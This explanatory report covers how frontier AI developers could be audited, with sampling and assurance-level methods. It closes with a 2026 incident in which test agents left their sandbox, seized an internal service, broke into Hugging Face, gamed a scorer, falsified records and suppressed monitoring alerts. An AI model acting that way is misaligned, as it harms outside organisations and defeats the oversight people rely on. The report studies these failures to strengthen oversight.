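The FAA's inspectors can check an aircraft factory against regulations on its quality system. Assessors of AI developers have no such shared standard, so they negotiate the scope of each assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could fulfil the Accord through assessments of very different rigour. The gap she describes is real, although her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

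Accountants have begun to fill part of this gap. Desai describes a joint scheme from an American accountancy body and the certification company AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The scheme may help a business decide whether to buy an agent, but it would probably be less useful to an assessor judging whether a developer should have continued a risky training run.

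A detailed standard could also become obsolete quickly or lock in today's weak methods. The National Law Review reasonably suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests might outlast technical rules. Britain's offshore safety cases take this approach, but they rely on officials who can challenge them.

Accreditation could establish who is competent to assess a developer. The Accord does not require assessors to be accredited, whereas even Gujarat's flawed scheme recertified its auditors every two years. One qualification might not be enough, because a researcher who can find deception in a model may never have examined a board's minutes, and an experienced auditor may not recognise a misleading test result. An accreditation body could require each team to include both.

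The largest gap is that no regulator is present every day. Two NRC resident inspectors at a power station provide 24 person-months of work a year. Apollo's six people will provide the same amount in four months if they all work full time, so OpenAI is receiving substantial outside attention. But OpenAI can decline to renew the agreement when the four months are over. A plant's owner, such as FirstEnergy at Davis-Besse, cannot make the NRC's inspectors leave, so they are still there when the next problem appears.

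## Carrying out an assessment at a frontier AI developer

An assessor with access to a frontier AI developer can follow much the same steps as at a refinery. The evidence is different because the hazard is software and most of the work leaves traces in computer logs.

### From the refinery to the AI developer

| Step | Evidence at a refinery | Evidence at a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Maintenance procedures and test schedules | The frontier AI framework and the instructions for testing models |
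| Records | Work orders, test certificates and permits | Logs of training runs, approvals, model changes and monitoring alerts |
| People | The competence of fitters and control-room staff | The competence of those who approve runs, design tests and review alerts |
| Finding and fixing problems | Reports of leaks, stuck valves and near misses | Reports of incidents and near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment |
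| Culture | Whether staff can stop unsafe work | Whether staff can halt a training run or delay a release |

Suppose the developer has committed in its framework to testing every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. The assessor asks for the test instructions, which should specify the version of the model, the tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and what result would stop the release. A model that fails a task once may succeed on the tenth attempt or with better tools, so a test with too few attempts or inadequate tools can make it look safer than it is. The assessor watches somebody run the test and tries to reproduce a few of the results.

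The assessor then picks one release and uses the logs to establish when the test finished, when the result reached the decision-maker, when that person approved the release and when customers got the model. If the approval came before the result, the test can't have influenced the decision. Later changes matter too, as they do with relief valves. If a developer tests a model in March and gives it internet access in April, somebody should have asked whether the March results still applied.

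Somebody also has to approve each large training run, in which a model learns from data on hundreds or thousands of chips. The assessor can check whether the approver recognises misleading test results by giving them an old test report with a known flaw and asking whether they would let the run go ahead. A doctorate in machine learning doesn't show that they have this skill. It also helps to ask what result would make them refuse.

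The assessor can test how the developer deals with problems by following one near miss from start to finish. For example, monitoring software may have caught an agent using a password it had found in a file. The assessor finds out who reported this, how severe managers judged it to be and whether anyone checked other models that had the same training. If the developer only trained the model not to use passwords from files, the agent may next use one it finds in an email. That repair would treat only a symptom, as the filter changes at Davis-Besse did.

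Interviews should cover the last few releases that somebody tried to delay, much as interviews at a plant cover times when production was stopped. If nobody remembers such an attempt, the assessor can choose a release with worrying test results and ask the people who ran the tests what they said at the time. The assessor can also ask everyone similar questions in an anonymous survey.

### Checking 59 runs out of 600

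Suppose a developer's register lists 600 high-risk training runs from the past year, each of which used at least 20,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Under the developer's rules, a named manager must approve each run before it starts, and monitoring software must stay on throughout.

The auditor starts with the computing logs, because a sample from the register can't include a run that nobody registered. The developer's 10,000 chips could supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. The registered runs used 52 million, and the developer can account for another 35 million through customer use, small experiments and idle time. The remaining 0.6 million is less than 1 per cent of the total but is enough for 30 high-risk runs.

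The auditor asks the team that schedules the chips to list every job in that remainder that used 20,000 chip-hours or more. The list has 14 jobs. Nine are registered runs that restarted under new numbers after hardware faults. The other five are missing from the register, and none has an approval.

The auditor then draws 59 of the 600 registered runs at random, which gives about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one faulty run if 5 per cent are faulty. For each run, the auditor checks that:

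- the approval came before the first entry in the computing log
- the approver had the authority to give it
- the settings and data were those the manager had approved
- the monitoring records cover every hour of the run
- somebody reviewed the alerts.

Suppose 57 of the 59 sampled runs are in order. Of the other two, a manager approved the first two days after it started, and the monitoring was off for six hours during the second. Two faulty runs in a sample of 59 are consistent with anywhere from about three to about 70 in the whole register, so the auditor can report that the controls sometimes fail, but not how often.

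The five unregistered runs are more worrying because they bypassed every control, as the unrecorded door-plug removal did at Boeing. The developer should find out how anyone was able to start them. It could then set the scheduling software to reject any large job without an approval number.

This check can miss training on chips that the developer rents from another company, so the auditor should compare the logs with the supplier's invoices. It can also miss a short extra training run that removes a model's safeguards, because such a run can use far fewer than 20,000 chip-hours. The auditor therefore needs to look for unexplained model versions in storage and sample the runs that the developer classed as low-risk.

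In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend both random sampling of logs and this kind of accounting for computing power. They warn that the accounting is technically hard to do well, and that auditors in less thorough assessments will probably have to trust the developer's figures.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal for assessing the whole company. It has nearly 50 authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and might gain from wider use of them. Their main argument is that an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways it can happen:

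- The auditor examines the best-known public model, while staff use a more capable one internally with fewer restrictions.
- The developer changes the model's tools, filters or instructions after the audit, so the results no longer describe what customers are using.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
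- The public service is secure, but thieves can reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the computing hardware and the company's decision-making as well as its models. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

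| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents and key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases, records of decisions and staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
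| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The hardware as well, with short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

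An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had repeated some of the company's tests and that staff had followed the approval procedure for that release. The auditor would also check that the tested model was the one customers were using.

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at the lower two levels the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they can examine anything that concerns them, and someone other than the company has to pay them. The accounting example above would fit AAL-2, because it could expose careless record-keeping but a determined company could falsify the logs.

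Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

Apollo's four months at OpenAI seem close to AAL-2 in length and technical access, but they fall short on the organisational side because Apollo's contact with staff was limited. Under the proposal, if a company refuses an auditor's request without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and not just note the gap. That rule would give OpenAI a stronger reason to agree to such requests.

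### Reviewing compliance with a framework

A more limited assessment checks only whether a developer follows its own frontier AI framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which evaluates whether the framework would keep the risks acceptable if everyone followed it.

Frameworks contain broad promises, so the reviewer may first have to turn each one into controls that somebody can check. For instance, a promise to test models before release could become four controls:

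1. A named person starts the tests.
2. The tests use the final version of the model.
3. The results reach the decision-maker before the decision.
4. Nobody can release the model without a recorded approval.

Alternatively, the reviewer could rate how mature each process is, much as Britain's rail regulator does. The reviewer could also work directly from the framework's wording, which is quicker but leaves more room for argument about what it requires.

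Homewood and colleagues outline three versions of the review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | An accounting firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Records of the work and technical systems as well |
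| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A public summary, with details for selected outsiders |
| If the developer is not complying | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
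| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version is cheap but provides little evidence. Accountants would read the policies and the company would announce the review, but nobody outside would learn the result. Occidental's permit system on Piper Alpha might have passed such a review. An accounting firm's name could also make the public more confident than the work justifies. The middle version is a more sensible starting point, because interviews can reveal when staff don't follow the policies.

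Research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, which is part of the case for compliance reviews. Staff may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, though after dismissals like those at OpenAI, they may instead withhold some of what they know.

Developers reasonably worry that a reviewer who learns how they protect their models could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest using reading rooms, logging every file the reviewer opens, and limiting each person's access to what their task requires. These precautions are familiar from banking and would also suit reviews of a refinery's security plans.

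Some developers have already promised outside reviews. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic committed to one about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of its compliance.

### An internal audit team

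An assessor who visits once a year will miss much of what happens between visits. An internal audit team stays in the company and reports to the board instead of the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices a developer has to make: what the team examines, who works in it, how often it audits and what it may see.

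The team can examine models, the systems around them, or governance. An audit of a model might check whether tests measure its real abilities and whether filters block harmful requests. An audit of the systems would cover access to the weights, monitoring and incident response. Auditors examining governance would ask who can approve or override a decision and what the board hears about it.

Findings about models go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost least and produce the longest-lasting findings, but can give false comfort if auditors do nothing else. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures but left known software flaws uncorrected, which attackers exploited in 2017.

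A developer's own employees know its systems and can work with secret material without taking it outside the company. However, a member of the safety team who moves into audit may check controls they helped to design, so the company needs a cooling-off period. An outside firm has auditing experience and looks more independent, but it needs sensitive information and may want to sell the company other services.

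Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. The share of work done in-house can change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. A developer could audit its governance on the same timetable and review its audit plan every quarter. After an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, the team could do a limited review in six to eight weeks. Software could continuously check things that change quickly, such as who has access to the weights, but somebody would then have to audit that software.

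How much the auditors can conclude depends on what they can access. Organisation charts and board minutes show what the company intends. Written procedures and system designs show whether a control could work, while interviews and incident records show whether people use it. To establish whether an automated control worked, the auditors need technical logs and test results. If they cannot get these, Gomez and colleagues want them to say plainly that they can give only limited assurance.

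The developer can reduce the security risk without refusing access. When Apollo studied deceptive behaviour in two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, it could read their internal reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. An internal team should need fewer such restrictions, which is one of the main arguments for having one. Making that team independent is harder than giving it access. Its head needs the same protection from managers as the head of a plant's safety specialists.

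### What scores based on public documents have found

Outsiders without access can still study what developers publish. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies risks, decides what is acceptable, reduces the risks and governs this process. A criterion scored 0 per cent if the framework didn't mention it and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One or more researchers scored each framework, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

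Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria were deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean a company is below the industry's normal standard. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median was 20. Most developers could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made.

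Some of the gaps are in the controls that matter most to an assessor. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. All 12 scored zero for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was one of the better arrangements for challenging managers, but the company's leaders could make decisions without the group's participation.

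The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public information on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a 35-question survey, which five answered. It arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

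Five companies appear in both exercises.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index score, out of 4.3 | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | F |

The two rankings are almost the same, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. For one of the six areas, the index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and both exercises relied mainly on what the companies chose to publish. If a company's documents are misleading, both scores will probably be wrong in the same direction.

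Each exercise also has its own weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues could tell whether a framework described a process but not whether the process was any good, and they disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The index includes indicators for whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Neither is much evidence of how well a company controls the models it has.

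Public documents are better evidence of how promises change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them. Anthropic explained its change at length, so outsiders can at least judge its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification when xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments.

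### Why a statement about culture is weak evidence

A few people can write a statement about risk culture in an afternoon, however their colleagues behave. Companies with poor habits have as much reason to publish one as companies with good habits. Suppose 95 per cent of developers with a strong culture would publish such a statement, and 90 per cent of those with a weak one. An assessor who starts with an even chance that a developer's culture is strong should raise that chance to only 51 per cent after reading its statement.

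Now suppose the assessor finds that a junior employee delayed a release last year and kept their job and prospects. If this would be true of 60 per cent of developers with a strong culture and 15 per cent of those with a weak one, the chance that this developer has a strong culture rises from 50 to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why past decisions deserve more attention than declarations. A delay costs the company money, so it is harder to fake than a declaration.

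Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because it said the company might survey employees about future developments in AI. The framework scored 75 per cent for encouraging people to speak up. But it scored 5 per cent for measures to reduce risk, and xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the usual account of its tests, despite a commitment to share the results. The experts who graded the index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

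Meta's case is similar. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company had undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising Meta.

Assessors can also underrate a company that publishes little because its lawyers worry about liability, but whose engineers routinely challenge one another. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the Future of Life Institute lists safety culture among the things its method may undervalue. Neither could interview staff, watch a release meeting or compare what managers say with what they reward.

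### Where the methods fit badly

NRC inspectors can grade most reactor faults on an agreed scale of risk, but AI developers have no comparable scale. In the framework study, every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" that cannot be tested. Several measured their risk against what competitors had already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

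An auditor can still check whether the developer chose its threshold before seeing the test results, and whether it moved the threshold afterwards. A regulator can also require the developer to justify its choice in a safety case, as offshore operators do. These measures would catch a company that changes its threshold to suit a release date, but they wouldn't show whether the original threshold was safe.

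Procedures also become outdated much faster than at a refinery, where a sound way of testing valves may work for decades. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two releases in three. A four-month AAL-2 audit could finish after the developer had replaced the model. The threats change as well. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

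Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would study governance and culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it occurred, and use software to monitor the settings of models in use. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they changed. For example, a favourable result for a model without internet access would expire as soon as the model got access. This seems workable, though a developer that changes its models every week might rarely have a valid finding about them, even if findings about its managers should last longer.

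Nuclear regulators also have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, while AI developers have only a few years of incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. So nobody can say with much confidence which weaknesses at a developer tend to come before a disaster. But even nuclear inspectors rely mostly on smaller failures, and AI developers can produce evidence of such failures on purpose by putting a model in the same situation thousands of times.

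If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour in that situation is probably below 3 in 10,000. A refinery could not test a valve this thoroughly. But at that rate, a model that handles 10 million such tasks a day could still misbehave up to 3,000 times a day. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how closely the trials resemble real use, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

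The last difficulty is that AI agents now do work that culture surveys ask people about. A survey might ask engineers whether they follow procedures, question surprising results and report faults. If an agent writes the code, runs the tests and drafts the report, the engineers' answers describe only a small part of how the work is done.

AI agents leave fuller records than people, so an assessor can examine thousands of their tasks. The assessor can also give an agent a task that it can finish on time only by skipping a required check, and count how often it skips the check. This is more like testing equipment than studying a culture, but both help show whether safety takes priority over speed when the two conflict.

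People still decide how far to trust the agents, so interviews remain useful. An engineer who approves 200 of an agent's changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the assessor should ask when they last rejected one. A second agent may check the changes first, but if both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes. The assessor can test both the second agent and the engineer by planting known faults in a sample of changes, then counting how many the agent catches and how many of the rest the engineer catches.

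## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about developers' controls

OpenAI's staff had real faults to catch in the summer of 2026. AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test.

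An accident investigator would want to know what the agents did, and also which employees saw signs of trouble, how they responded, and who could have stopped the test.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report contains enough dates to reconstruct much of this.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service | No response recorded |
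| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet use |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down |
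| 6–7 July | | Staff closed the known gaps and resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | No response until an alert on 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until an alert on 19 July |

By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents in this test were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who could have overruled them.

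In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Yet one team had seen the messages in May, and responders had seen them in June. The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse had similarly failed to connect what they knew.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July also resemble what happened at Davis-Besse. Staff rebuilt the service and closed the gaps the agents had used, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started.

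OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's builders had said that some tasks might be impossible. Someone who asked in early July why the agents kept attacking the service might have discovered this.

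Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. That is accurate, but hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and developers routinely see models cheat on tests, so the decision of 27 June is understandable. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but its report concentrates on technical lessons, and a separate review of its incident response was still under way.

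### Who noticed, and who could stop the test

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

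The agents had been back on the internet for more than 11 days when the alert came. OpenAI identified their connection to Hugging Face nine days after the first break-in, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public a day later.

OpenAI then stopped the hacking tests. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running. An assessor would ask why the list of running models was incomplete, because a company can't reliably stop a model it doesn't know is running.

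The new rules give responders more authority. When OpenAI's monitoring software finds worrying behaviour, it should notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they seem to have needed one to stop it, and the new rule is much safer when nobody understands what is happening.

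OpenAI had not finished this system by August. It was building tools to halt a type of test across the whole company, and to stop a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. It had not fully set out who decides whether to pause work, isolate a system or restart it.

An assessor could test the rule with an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and read the record of past alerts. Suppose the software pages staff ten times a week and one alert in 100 is real. Staff will see a real one about every ten weeks, and may get used to dismissing the rest. The assessor should pick some dismissed alerts at random and check the reasons.

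OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company made the estimate already knowing what to look for. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has since pointed to OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

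### What METR could and couldn't examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the behaviour of the agents that hacked Hugging Face. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

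The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and his colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had found a way to generate the required answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had produced them. If Wijk and his colleagues are right, guarding the answers more closely would not have prevented the attack.

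The researchers had little time and a narrow brief. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although the original plan was for two days. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed a list of seven questions. Nearly all the agent records they read dated from 7 July or later. The brief excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers therefore could not investigate why staff let the test continue in June or who restarted it in July, the questions an organisational assessor would most want answered.

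OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the work. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclose that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

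The three researchers had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse the records. Readers discussing the investigation on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that the researchers mostly used a model that had played a small part in the attack. The researchers also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. One reader complained that the team was too small and its brief too narrow. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice when their first access proved insufficient. In a separate comment, a reader argued that nobody should call the report independent and that serious incidents need an investigator with powers like those of the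 US National Transportation Safety Board.

The critics are right about the restrictions, but the report is still good evidence of what the agents did, especially since it contradicts OpenAI on the motive. It reveals very little about how OpenAI managed the test.

In about 7 per cent of the records the researchers evaluated, an agent had falsified some part, always on a small scale. This should worry any assessor who plans to rely on computer logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to alter such records affected the logs its monitors use. An assessor would want to confirm this by comparing the agents' records with a copy that the agents could not change.

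### Similar incidents elsewhere

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest break-in dated from April. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests run by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

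A faulty set-up is a more familiar failure than hundreds of agents working together. An operator can reduce the risk by having a second person check the settings before a test starts, much as a second fitter checks a refitted valve. An assessor could ask to see records of these checks for a random sample of tests. The pause gave Anthropic time to make repairs, but it doesn't show that the next test will have the right settings.

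METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log every incident systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Nuclear plants already do much of this through their corrective-action programmes.

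Such a log should include the date an incident began, the date the developer discovered it and the date it told those affected. These dates show how quickly the developer detects and discloses incidents. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer discovered the incident after nine days and told those affected less than a day later. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The dates matter just as much in that case, because a government that learns of such access late has less time to protect the people whose data are at risk.

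### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court had ruled on his allegations when IBTimes UK reported the case.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and kept testing its models despite evidence that the safeguards could not contain them. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

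The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office, and would continue to do so.

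METR's count of incidents at other companies supports the first part of that reply, but one developer can still mismanage a problem that every developer shares. The state has an interest in describing OpenAI's conduct as harshly as the facts allow.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. After July the company searched millions of records of its models' behaviour, and a search that large will find incidents nobody had noticed. As with problem reports at a nuclear plant, a high total may come from poor control, thorough searching or both. An assessor would need the date, severity and outcome of each incident, and the number of tests in which they occurred. The state says OpenAI has refused to supply such details.

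The allegation about culture needs different evidence. A company that values speed over safety might restart a dangerous test after two days, but so might one whose staff didn't understand the danger or had no rule requiring them to stop. The test schedule, emails about the restart and interviews with the people on call could help distinguish these explanations. If the case goes to trial, the state may obtain some of this evidence.

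California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though it may count differently. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it seeks could matter more than the money, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

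### Has deviance become normal?

Bonta's account suggests that the company knew the danger and went ahead. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, offer another explanation, based on Vaughan's idea that organisations gradually come to accept departures from their own standards. They argue that well-meaning developers can follow every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

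They name four causes of the drift:

- Pressure to produce makes people who urge caution prove that something is unsafe.
- Each release that goes well seems to confirm that the last decision was right.
- Divisions between teams keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

The paper finds these causes in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents. It also finds signs of all four at AI developers, including safety researchers who resigned in protest and safety policies that the companies write and enforce themselves.

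Part of OpenAI's timeline matches the third cause, because the team that saw the agents' messages in May did not convey their significance to the leaders handling the July incident. OpenAI's attitude to cheating may be the best candidate for normalised deviance. In its report, the company calls cheating on tests a long-standing problem found in all the leading models and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen. Staff who expect models to cheat may see an agent's attack on a shared service to pass a test as another trick to patch.

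The paper's evidence is much weaker than its argument. It presents no new data from inside a developer and, like accident reports, draws its three historical cases only from disasters. It cites the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The attack shows that agents can escape a test, but not that OpenAI's standards had slipped beforehand.

Barkett and colleagues admit most of this. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised policies could also come from organisations that are learning. They suggest that changes to safety policies should follow new information about safety if developers are learning, and competitors' moves if standards are drifting. Researchers could test this on published policies, though the result would be unclear when a company revises its policy just after both a rival's release and a new safety result.

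They advise developers to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. This advice is useful even if the theory turns out to be wrong. If someone had objected in writing on 27 June, whoever restarted the tests on 7 July would have had an objection to answer.

### What an assessment could have found beforehand

An assessor who had examined OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have found some of the weaknesses behind the attack by asking ordinary questions. Finding others would have required experts to attack the systems or experiment on the models.

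| Weakness | How someone might have found it before July |
|---|---|
| No firm rule for stopping a suspicious test | Ask on-call staff when they would stop one, and when they last did |
| Warnings that did not reach the right leaders | Follow one unusual event from the team that saw it to the person who decided what to do |
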